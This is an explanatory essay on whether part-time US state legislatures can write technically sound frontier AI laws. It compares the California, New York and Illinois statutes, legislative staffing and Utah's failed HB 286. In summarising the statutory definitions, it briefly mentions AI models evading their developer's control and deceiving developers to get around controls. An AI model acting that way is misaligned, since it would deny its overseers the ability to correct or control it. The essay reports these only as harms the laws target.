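# Can part-time state legislatures write technically sound rules for frontier AI?

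## Frontier AI laws, part-time legislatures and what "technically sound" means

A frontier AI law is a statute that places safety duties on the companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three US states have enacted one: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 (almost entirely rewritten the following March) and Illinois in July 2026. Congress has not passed one. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary federal scheme for testing models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

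The binding rules come from state legislatures, and in most states the legislators need another income. A frontier AI law has to specify which models it covers, what their developers must do and which events they must report. Each of these is a technical judgement about a technology that changes by the month. It is reasonable to worry that someone who makes law for half the year and runs a farm or a law practice for the rest may struggle to write such a law. But the legislatures that have passed these laws do not fit that description, so their record is harder to interpret than it first appears.

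### What the laws cover

Frontier models are, loosely, "the largest and most powerful" AI systems, in the words of *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's briefing on the state's bill. A statute needs a more precise definition, and all three states chose one based on a count of arithmetic operations.

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs improve. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, and training compute is the total number of operations used. A compute threshold is the total above which a law applies. In all three states it is 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, which would take a machine doing a billion billion operations per second a little over three years. The threshold is a total, like the miles on an odometer, but specialists sometimes get this wrong. CSIS, for example,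 expands the usual unit, the FLOP, as operations "per second", which would make it a speed. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that the number matches one in President Biden's Executive Order 14110.

Under the California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier model must exceed the compute threshold and also be a foundation model, meaning one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. A very large weather simulator would presumably not qualify. The compute count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further rounds of training that adapt an existing model), so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one training effort into stages.

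Anyone who trains or starts training such a model is a "frontier developer". A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has most of the duties.

Those duties turn on two more defined terms. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

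- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The developer must report any "critical safety incident" to the state. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. It also covers loss of control of a model, or tampering with or theft of its weights, if this causes death or injury. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

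The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat these definitions almost word for word.

### Four bills, three laws

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the first attempt at a frontier AI law, in the California Legislature in February 2024. The bill, formally the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers to have a written safety and security protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely before starting the first training run. AGORA's summary, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), also lists annual audits, incident reports within 72 hours and a new regulatory board. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (BillSponsor, *California Senate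 Bill 1047*), then convened a group of experts to work out what a better law would look like. CSIS found the shutdown requirement in none of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. The law is mostly about disclosure, as the title of Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) suggests. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The law requires it to follow that framework, so large developers write a good part of the rule that binds them. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model. Large ones must also send the state regular summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment of the risks from models they use in-house. Employees who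 work on these risks get whistleblower protection.

New York's RAISE Act exists in two versions that are easy to confuse. Both houses passed the first on 12 June 2025 (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025). That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on training compute. It covered some smaller models "distilled" from frontier ones, meaning trained on a larger model's output to reproduce its abilities. It also banned the release of any frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

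Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump issued an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). She signed it on the understanding that the legislature would later pass changes they had agreed, which New Yorkers call a chapter amendment. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the amendment was introduced on 6 January 2026 and passed the second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

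Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact, which is fair but understates the overall change. The amendment repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that closely resembles California's law. It removed the ban on risky releases and the coverage of distilled models. New York added a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services. The office can make further rules, and large developers pay its costs.

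Illinois moved fastest. The Senate passed SB 315 on 21 May 2026 and the General Assembly adopted it on 29 May, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three statutes as versions of one template, and a side-by-side reading supports this. The main Illinois addition is a yearly audit by an independent firm, which neither other state requires.

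| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
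| Deadline if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

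These dates and sums follow the bill texts where the texts give them, because secondary accounts disagree. Accounts that give RAISE fines of $30 million describe the repealed version. Amendments cut the maximum penalty in California's bill from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature. For Illinois, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the same penalties as the bill text.

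As of early December 2026, only California's law is in operation, so most of what anyone can know about how well these statutes work has to come from reading them.

### Which legislatures are part-time

The usual classification comes from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the legislatures' own association. NCSL's *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures* (2021) sorts the 50 states by how much of a full-time job the work takes, what it pays and how many staff the legislature employs:

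- Full-time (10 states). Members usually spend 80 percent or more of a full-time job on legislative work, and in most of these states the pay is enough to live on.
- Hybrid (26 states). Members typically report spending more than two-thirds of a full-time job on the work, but usually cannot live on the pay.
- Part-time (14 states). Members spend about half of a full-time job on it, for low pay and with small staffs. NCSL also calls these "citizen" legislatures.

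The classes are based on data from 2014 and 2015, so a borderline state may now belong in a different class. State Innovation Exchange's *The State of State Legislatures*, for example, still uses the scheme.

Whether most state legislatures are part-time depends on whether hybrid legislatures count. NCSL classifies only 14 as part-time, but members generally need another source of income in 40 states.

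The three states that have enacted frontier AI laws, California, New York and Illinois, all have full-time legislatures. NCSL puts California and New York in the top tier of the full-time class, with Michigan and Pennsylvania. Illinois is in a lower tier, "Full-time Lite", with Alaska, Hawaii, Massachusetts, Ohio and Wisconsin. CSIS also compares two bills that were still pending in mid-2026, from Michigan and Massachusetts, which are full-time as well. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three enacted laws "essentially a national framework", though they all come from the full-time class, which makes up a fifth of the country's state legislatures.

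Full-time legislatures mostly belong to the most populous states, and California is home to several frontier AI companies. Those states might well have passed laws first even with part-time legislatures. The absence of a frontier AI law in Montana or Wyoming is therefore weak evidence that either state could not write one.

The three statutes offer some direct evidence on whether any state legislature can write technically sound rules for frontier AI. But no part-time legislature has enacted such a statute, so whether one could write sound rules has to be judged from indirect evidence: what resources part-time legislatures have, where they get their expertise, and what happens when they borrow another state's text.

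### Four tests of technical soundness

A law can be technically sound without being strict or wise. Whether New York should forbid the release of dangerous models is a policy choice, and people who understand the technology well disagree about it. An example of a technical question is whether a developer can tell, before release, if its model poses an "unreasonable risk". Hochul's objection to the first RAISE text was partly technical. In the approval message that Berman and Oberfield quote, she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

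Four tests separate the technical matter from the policy choice.

1. **Definitions.** The law's definitions should pick out the systems its authors meant to regulate. A compute threshold fails this test if a model just as dangerous as the covered ones can be trained for a tenth of the arithmetic.
2. **Duties.** Developers should be able to carry out what the law requires, and someone else should be able to check that they did. A duty to follow a published safety framework means little if nobody outside the company can compare the document with what its engineers do.
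3. **Triggers.** The events that start a reporting deadline should be the ones the state needs to hear about, early enough to matter. If the clock starts only once somebody has been hurt, a theft of model weights can go unreported during the weeks when a warning would have been most useful.
4. **Revision.** There should be a working route for changing the rules as the technology changes. California's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether the main definitions need updating, but the legislature still has to act on the advice.

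California's legislators plainly had something like the first two in mind. SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, requires the Department of Technology to consider whether a developer can know before training begins that the law will apply to it, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. These are good criteria, and they help explain the appeal of a compute threshold, since a company can estimate in advance how much computation training will use but can't know its model's abilities until the model exists.

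A part-time legislature could copy California's definitions, duties and triggers word for word, and its law would initially be as sound as California's on those three tests. Revision is harder, because someone in the state has to notice that a number is out of date, understand what should replace it and get a bill passed while the legislature is in session, which takes time and staff.

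## The time, pay and staff of state legislatures

Even part-time legislators spend an average of 57 percent of a full-time job on legislative work, compared with 84 percent for members of full-time legislatures, according to NCSL. The gap in staff is much wider, with the average full-time legislature having nearly eight times as many employees as the average part-time one.

| Average for each class | Full-time | Hybrid | Part-time | Year of data |
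|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a full-time job | 84% | 74% | 57% | 2014 |
| Yearly compensation, including allowances | $82,358 | $41,110 | $18,449 | 2014 |
| Legislative staff | 1,250 | 469 | 160 | 2015 |
| Yearly salary | $75,415 | $30,485 | $12,838 | 2020 |

The figures are old, and those for time are imprecise because NCSL asked legislators to estimate their own hours. The estimates include campaigning and help for constituents as well as work on bills. *Overview of Legislative Staff and Staffing Structures*, an NCSL slide deck by Williams, gives 54 percent rather than 57 for part-time legislatures in the same year. The salary row comes from the Oregon Legislature's *2020 Legislative Compensation Landscape*. It seems to leave out daily allowances, so the lower numbers don't mean pay fell after 2014. Ballotpedia's *Comparison of state legislative salaries* has 2025 salaries for individual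 states but still repeats the 2014 class averages.

The newest count of legislative staff, NCSL's 2021 census, found more than 33,000 people working for state and territorial legislatures. That was 1 percent fewer than in 2015, so the class averages have probably not changed much. New York, California and Pennsylvania each had at least 2,000 and together employed nearly a quarter of the total. Utah had between 100 and 299, and Wyoming and South Dakota had fewer than 100.

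These totals cover everyone on the payroll at the busiest point of the session, including people hired only for those weeks. This helps explain why New Mexico's part-time legislature falls in a higher band (500 to 999) than Ohio's full-time one (300 to 499). *A Report on Legislative Professionalism for the State of New Mexico*, by Krebs and Rocca, puts the legislature's permanent staff at about 168, using data up to 2015.

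Session length varies too. The political scientist Peverill Squire keeps the standard data on it. *A Squire Index Update* (Squire, 2023) counts 11 states with no limit on how many days the legislature may meet and 28 whose constitutions set a strict limit. Wyoming's constitution allows 40 legislative days in odd-numbered years and 20 in even-numbered ones, according to Squire's *Full-Time and Part-Time Legislatures*. Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold a regular session only every other year.

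A short session gives outsiders less time to find a mistake in a definition before the vote, but a long session does not guarantee scrutiny. Illinois's full-time legislature gave SB 315 final approval eight days after the Senate passed it.

### What staff do with a technical bill

Williams lists a dozen kinds of legislative staff, from librarians to sergeants-at-arms. Only a few of them would shape a frontier AI bill.

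Bill drafters, usually lawyers, turn a legislator's idea into text that fits the state's existing code. They check that every duty falls on a defined party and that a term keeps the same meaning throughout. A careful drafter might well catch a compute threshold written in operations per second instead of total operations, but would not normally judge whether 10^26 operations is the right threshold.

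Before a hearing, committee and research analysts brief members on what the bill would change, what other states have done and who objects. They are the staff best placed to ask whether a cheaper model could be as dangerous as the ones the bill covers.

Fiscal analysts estimate what a bill would cost the state. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note H.B. 286* (2026) estimated that the state's 2026 frontier AI bill would cost its Department of Commerce $54,800 once and then $208,000 a year for enforcement and reporting. That might pay for one or two specialists. The note includes a standard reminder that such estimates do not measure a bill's benefits, so members could not learn from it whether the bill would work.

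Personal aides work for a single legislator. They can follow one subject for months, talk to researchers and companies, and read each amendment to see what it would do to the bill.

Small legislatures tend to have central nonpartisan offices but lack personal aides for members. Among Williams's examples, Texas and Colorado, both hybrid legislatures, give members personal staff. Williams lists none for the part-time legislatures of Idaho, Kansas and Utah, though each has at least one central nonpartisan agency. Utah's fiscal office has a director and 15 analysts, the same as Colorado's, while Wisconsin's full-time legislature has 25. A part-time legislator can therefore expect competent drafting and a cost estimate, but must follow the science after work or find someone else to do it. Krebs and Rocca (2020) found that most New Mexico legislators had no staff of their own, and recommended permanent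 staff for individual members as the best way to increase the legislature's capacity.

### The Squire index

Political scientists usually combine pay, session length and staff into one number, the Squire index of legislative professionalism. Squire divides a state's legislative salary by that of Congress, does the same for days in session and for staff per member, and averages the three ratios:

score = (pay ratio + session ratio + staff ratio) ÷ 3

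A legislature that matched Congress on time, pay and staff would score 1. The median state scored 0.235 in 2021. State legislatures came closest to Congress in days in session (a median ratio of 0.350) and were furthest from it in staff per member (0.101).

California scored highest, at 0.732. Squire also publishes a version that averages only pay and staff, on which California scored 0.681. Together, the two scores imply a session ratio of 0.834 (3 × 0.732 − 2 × 0.681). California paid its legislators $114,877 in 2020, about 66 percent of the $174,000 that members of Congress receive. Given that pay ratio, the score of 0.681 implies that a California legislator has about 70 percent as much staff as a member of Congress.

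Utah scored 0.101, the fifth lowest. Its pay and staff averaged 6 percent of the congressional level (0.061). By the same subtraction, its legislature met for about 18 percent as many days as Congress (3 × 0.101 − 2 × 0.061 = 0.181).

| State | NCSL class | Pay and staff, averaged | Days in session | Squire index, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Full-time | 0.681 | 0.83 | 0.732 |
| New York | Full-time | 0.526 | 1.05 | 0.699 |
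| Rhode Island | Part-time | 0.087 | 0.84 | 0.337 |
| Illinois | Full-time | 0.288 | 0.42 | 0.331 |
| Utah | Part-time | 0.061 | 0.18 | 0.101 |

Rhode Island scores slightly above Illinois, which has enacted a frontier AI law, on Squire's index. This is mostly an artefact of averaging the 2019 and 2020 sessions, since many legislatures delayed adjourning in 2020 because of the pandemic. With a four-year average, Illinois moves back ahead, 0.352 to 0.312. On pay and staff alone, Illinois ranks fifth in the country and Rhode Island 36th. Squire considers session days the noisiest part of the index, and the pay-and-staff column is probably a better guide to technical drafting.

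Even that column measures only resources. Krebs and Rocca stress that "professionalism", as their field uses the word, does not imply competence or skill. A staff count includes lawyers, press secretaries and security guards equally, and doesn't show whether any of them knows how developers train AI models.

### What professionalism changes

The research suggests that a legislature's time, pay and staff affect its laws, though none of it directly measures whether those laws are technically sound.

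The most relevant work is on whether legislatures learn from each other's results. In *When the smoke clears*, Shipan and Volden (2014) studied state laws restricting young people's access to tobacco. States were more likely to emulate other states that had succeeded in limiting youth smoking. Professional legislatures were especially likely to do so, and so were states whose own cities had already tried such rules. Shipan and Volden concluded that internal expertise and external learning are "complements, rather than substitutes". This is evidence against the idea that a small legislature can make up for having few staff by learning from what works elsewhere, since doing that well seems to take staff too.

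Shipan and Volden (2006) reached a similar conclusion in an earlier study, *Bottom-Up Federalism*, which followed three kinds of anti-smoking rule as they spread from city governments to states. Whether city rules led to state laws depended on how professional the legislature was and how strong the state's health advocates were.

It is harder for states to learn from each other about frontier AI. A legislator can look up youth smoking rates in another state, but frontier AI laws are meant to prevent disasters that are rare or have never happened, and California's law has been in force only since January 2026. No state yet has a success that another could recognise and copy, so for now the advantage that Shipan and Volden found may matter less than it did with tobacco.

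Professional legislatures also take on harder subjects. Squire's review of recent work cites one study in which they were more inclined to adopt complex regulatory policies and another in which their members introduced more bills on scientific issues. In less professional legislatures, government officials do more of the drafting and members copy more text from elsewhere.

State legislatures also differ in how much their statutes spell out and how much they leave to agencies. In a 2002 book summarised in Wikisum's *Deliberate discretion*, John Huber and Charles Shipan measured the detail of state laws on Medicaid managed care by their length, reasoning that longer statutes leave officials less discretion. They argued that legislators need both a reason to write detailed law, such as distrust of the governor, and the capacity to write it. Bitzer's doctoral dissertation, *Deciding to Delegate*,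 examined welfare statutes that 16 states enacted from 1998 to 2000 and found that more professional legislatures left agencies less discretion. Boushey and McGrath (2016) emphasise the balance between the branches. They argue that delegation is more of a necessity than a choice in most states, which pair a citizen legislature with a fully professional executive.

Delegation to an agency could suit frontier AI, because an agency with power to change the compute threshold can do so when a legislature that meets for 20 days is out of session. But this only helps if the agency employs people who understand the subject, and a state that spends little on its legislature may also spend little on such staff.

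All of these findings are correlations across at most 50 states, and professional legislatures are mostly in large, rich states, which also have bigger universities, more lobbyists and more companies to regulate. A study can adjust for some of these differences, but nobody has assigned staff to legislatures at random to see whether their laws improve. The studies also measure things that are easy to count, namely length, complexity and the number of science bills, rather than technical soundness. A long, complex bill on a scientific subject can still define its main term badly.

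### AI bills in full-time, hybrid and part-time states

Professionalism is less closely linked to AI legislation than the general research would suggest. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, analysed 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. They expected professional legislatures to have an advantage in such a technical field, but found no statistically significant relationship between professionalism and the introduction of AI bills. However, the data end before the boom in generative AI, and many of the early laws did little more than set up a study or promote the industry.

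*The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* (Langehennig, 2025) compared Squire scores for legislative professionalism with counts of AI bills in 43 states for 2023 and 2024. California, New York and Massachusetts had both high scores and many bills, while North Dakota, Kentucky and Idaho had one bill each. Two hybrid legislatures were exceptions. Virginia ranked 33rd for professionalism and 5th for AI bills, and Texas ranked 24th and 7th. The paper simply compared rankings and did not adjust for population or wealth.

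Party and wealth may explain more. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 bills introduced between January 2023 and October 2025. It used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions shared by states with many bills or by states with few. Younger, richer and Democratic-leaning states introduced more. The study describes two barriers, a lack of capacity and a lack of political appetite. It did not measure legislative staff or session length, so "capacity" mostly means state wealth. A follow-up, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), found that richer states also have more AI bills fail, both in number and as a proportion, so wealth evidently helps legislators introduce AI bills more than pass them.

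The number of state AI bills has grown quickly, although trackers define an AI bill differently. The Wilder School at Virginia Commonwealth University counted nearly 900 from 2019 to 2024, of which 142 passed. The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026), which argues for a federal framework in place of state rules, cites NCSL's tracker as showing over 1,000 in 2025 alone. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* counted only 260 by 27 June 2025, of which 22 had passed.

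By 20 March 2026, lawmakers in 44 states and Washington, D.C., had introduced over 800 more, by NCSL's count. Four legislatures meet every other year and had no regular session in 2026, which probably explains why most of the other six states are absent from the count. Thirteen states had enacted or adopted 14 measures.

Very few of these bills concern frontier models. The 2026 total includes 188 on deepfakes, for instance. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) describes a shift during 2025 from sweeping frameworks towards narrower bills based on transparency, such as California's SB 53.

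Hybrid legislatures have been active on AI more broadly, but none has yet enacted a frontier AI law. Brookings found that Texas had passed more AI measures than any other state by mid-2025, even though its legislature meets in regular session only every second year. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that requires risk assessments and steps to prevent discrimination for "high-risk" AI systems. DU-CAID, a research centre at the University of Denver, likens the law's approach to that of the European Union's AI Act and notes that legislators narrowed the law considerably under pressure from the technology industry. The law regulates AI by how people use it and has no compute threshold. A New Jersey bill, S 1802, is closer to the frontier laws. It was pending in March 2026 and would make companies run AI safety tests and report the results to the state.

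### Utah's frontier AI bill

The clearest attempt at such a law in a part-time legislature was Utah's HB 286, introduced in January 2026. Its sponsor, Representative Doug Fiefia, is a Republican and a former Google executive, according to PYMNTS (2026). Part-time legislators have other careers, some of them in technology, and staff counts don't measure the knowledge they bring from that work. Fiefia also had "extensive input from AI experts and child safety groups", according to his announcement in Utah Policy, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*.

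The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), in the substitute version that a House committee approved, has the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test as California's law, and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. The main duties on large developers and the reporting deadlines also match California's.

Utah's HB 286 arguably defines reportable incidents better than the California law it resembles. In California, the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it leads to death or injury. HB 286 would have required a report of any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any accidental release of them. Loss of control over a model would also have been reportable if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone had been hurt.

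The bill's main addition to the template, on child safety, is less sound. Developers would have had to report any incident in which a chatbot treated a minor in a way that, if a human had done it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury or "severe emotional distress". The duty applied to chatbots with at least a million monthly users, so a company would have had to judge intent or recklessness in a vast number of private conversations, with no human state of mind to examine. The rule also covered only large frontier developers, so it would not have applied to a start-up that built a companion app for teenagers on someone else's model.

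The drafting also has small slips. One section's heading refers to the transfer of developers' obligations, but the section contains no rule on it. Another section lets any frontier developer redact its published documents but requires only large ones to explain why. Neither slip would have made much practical difference, since the publishing duties fell on large developers anyway. A few more weeks of editing would probably have fixed both.

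Utah's HB 286 does not fit the research on delegation very well, since that research implies that a citizen legislature will leave more to an agency. The bill let the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy make rules only on how to report incidents and on what to accept if equivalent federal requirements appeared, though the office would also have had to recommend changes to the law every year from November 2027. New York's full-time legislature gave its new office broader powers. One bill proves little, but it suggests that a legislature working from a ready template can produce detailed text without much capacity of its own.

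A Utah House committee voted 8 to 0 for HB 286 on 27 January, with two members absent (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On 5 February the House "circled" the bill, which in Utah means holding it on the calendar without a vote, according to the timeline from PRIA, a bill-tracking service. A week later, the White House issued a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), declaring the administration "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill".

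It is hard to be certain what stopped the bill, because the hold came before the memo. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 15 February, reported that White House officials had been urging Fiefia for two weeks not to move it forward. According to an Axios source, the officials offered no changes that would have made it acceptable. HB 286 was partly a child safety bill, and President Trump's December order against state AI laws had hinted at an exemption for child safety, as Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* (2026) points out.

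Utah's Republican leaders disagreed about the White House's pressure over the AI bill. Governor Spencer Cox objected to federal interference in state policy on AI and children (KUER, *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Schultz was more sympathetic to Washington, telling reporters that he understood its concerns about states writing rules that touch on national security (Cabrera, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance*, 2026). Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone dropped the bill because its definitions were wrong or its duties unworkable. In Denford and colleagues' terms, the barrier was political, and much of the pressure came from outside the state.

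Schultz said the House would keep studying the proposal. On 6 March, 38 days after the committee vote, the House struck the enacting clause from HB 286, without which a bill cannot become law. BillTrack50 lists HB 286 among the bills not passed. The House passed Fiefia's separate bill on companion chatbots 68 to 1. That bill then fell three votes short in the Senate in the last days of the session, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*.

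## Where legislators get technical knowledge

Utah's HB 286 drew on its sponsor's years at Google and on advice from outside experts. California has a far larger legislative staff, but its legislators also relied on outsiders, first advocacy groups and then a panel of academics convened by the governor. This reliance is riskier in a part-time legislature, where members have fewer staff to check what outsiders tell them.

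### Groups that sponsor bills

In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author. A "sponsor" is an outside organisation that proposes the bill or helps to write and promote it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice as sponsors of the first frontier AI bill. The last two also sponsored SB 53, joined by the Secure AI Project, according to the committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)*.

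Sponsors pay their own staff, so their help costs the state nothing. The committee analyses name the sponsors but not their donors, and don't show who drafted which clause.

SB 1047 contained a good deal of technical thought. The March 2024 version anticipated that outsiders might bring out a dangerous ability in a model by training it further after release. But it also required a developer to decide, before training began, whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a "hazardous capability". A developer that could rule this out had to certify so under penalty of perjury. Otherwise it had to adopt a list of safeguards, as many developers presumably would have, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

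Supporters of these bills could also call on well-known scientists. Senator Scott Wiener's office released statements supporting SB 1047, beginning with those of Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of deep learning. The registered supporters of SB 53 included Redwood Research, Apart Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which all do technical research on AI safety. Few state capitals have that many specialists willing to write in about a bill.

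### Legislators who know the subject

Some legislators already have technical knowledge when they take office, and it costs the state nothing beyond their salaries. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the State Assembly, has a master's degree in computer science and used to work for the data company Palantir.

A technically informed legislator may influence many others. The Rutgers Policy Lab (2024) cites earlier findings that state legislators with scientific training are often trusted sources of scientific information for their colleagues. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes research on legislators who moved to a new committee in the middle of a term. Their usual co-sponsors began voting with them more often on that committee's subjects, which suggests that legislators notice who has become well informed and follow them.

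In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*, Zelizer (2018) tested whether information changes legislators' positions by randomly choosing which state legislators would receive policy research on pending proposals. The Niskanen Center introduces his work as part of "an optimistic account of lawmakers". The experiment took place in a single Southern state and did not concern frontier AI, where the research is much less settled.

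This is fairly encouraging for a part-time legislature, because it suggests that a chamber can manage with a few informed members. But the arrangement is fragile, because if colleagues follow the one member who understands compute thresholds, nobody is likely to catch that member's mistakes, and the chamber loses that knowledge when the member leaves. A career in software also does not make someone an expert on biological weapons or the security of model weights.

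Legislators can share what they know across state lines. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank whose funders include many technology companies, convened a multistate working group of legislators on AI, which Connecticut state senator James Maroney helped lead. Such a group lets members without personal staff meet specialists and compare definitions, but its convenor has considerable influence over which specialists they meet.

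### Staff, fellows and hearings

Committee staff do some of the checking in California. While analysing SB 1047, Senate Judiciary Committee staff noted that earlier amendments had left stray words in the definition of a covered model. Wiener agreed to remove the phrase "in 2024", a small correction to the definition on which the whole bill depended.

Even a large staff can get the technical material wrong. SB 1047 set one threshold for models, a total of 10^26 operations, and another for computing clusters, a speed of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach the model threshold in about twelve days. A year later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's 10^26 figure as operations "per second", the same mistake CSIS made. The error did not reach the text of SB 53.

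Staff also have to judge technical objections. The AI Alliance, an industry coalition, complained of SB 1047's "technically infeasible requirements" in a statement quoted in the Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. Some critics worried about how the shutdown requirement would affect openly released models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in its bill analysis that models people download "will not contain an immutable kill switch". This was a useful answer to a specific fear, but in the same passage the committee called the bill's risk assessments "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect, which is closer to advocacy than to neutral advice.

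An early version of SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division within the Department of Technology, whose duties included giving the Legislature technical help, on request, with any bill about AI. The bill that Newsom vetoed instead provided for a Board of Frontier Models in a different agency, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 53 created neither body. Under that law, the Department of Technology advises each year only on the definitions of frontier models and their developers.

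Science fellowships are a cheaper option. The California Council on Science and Technology gives scientists and engineers with doctorates one-year placements in legislative offices. Congress has drawn on similar expertise. *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2025) describes the experience of a machine-learning researcher who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory from 2003 to 2022. Someone with that background could quickly tell a legislator whether a definition makes sense. But a one-year fellow may leave just after learning how a bill moves through committee.

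Hearings put expertise on the public record, but the bill's author chooses the opening witnesses. At an Assembly hearing on SB 53, according to a transcript published by CalMatters, Wiener introduced Adam Billen of Encode and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, whose organizations both sponsored the bill. The law's findings nevertheless cite testimony from legislative hearings as evidence of advances in AI that could pose catastrophic risks. Hearings test technical claims best when someone on the committee knows enough to ask follow-up questions.

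AI models could also help small staffs. In 2024 Arizona Representative Alexander Kolodin used ChatGPT to help define a deepfake in a bill that became law. For a legislator with no aide, a model could compare the California, New York and Illinois statutes clause by clause in minutes. But a person would still have to decide whether the comparison is right and whether the threshold is sensible. Using a drafting tool from a company that the bill would regulate would create a conflict of interest.

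### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

The fullest attempt to give a state legislature independent advice on frontier AI began with Newsom's veto of SB 1047. He argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous. He also wanted any law to be based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was going.

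Newsom therefore convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models in September 2024. Its task, as quoted by Senator Scott Wiener's office, was to "help California develop workable guardrails". Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. The committee's citation of the report lists Bommasani and Singer as its first two authors.

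The group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. Academics, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter. The final version, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out on 17 June. Three weeks later, Wiener announced amendments to SB 53 that drew on the report's recommendations, according to Encode AI (2025), also known as Encode Justice.

The group argued largely from history. Researchers at ExxonMobil, for example, modelled future global warming with considerable accuracy while the company's public statements stressed uncertainty. The group concluded that governments should use a company's knowledge of its own product but have others verify its claims, an approach it called "trust but verify". It added that AI companies need not have the same motives as oil or tobacco companies, and that many had already published safety frameworks.

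SB 53's findings credit the group with "sound principles", and the law follows many of them. It departs from others in ways that matter.

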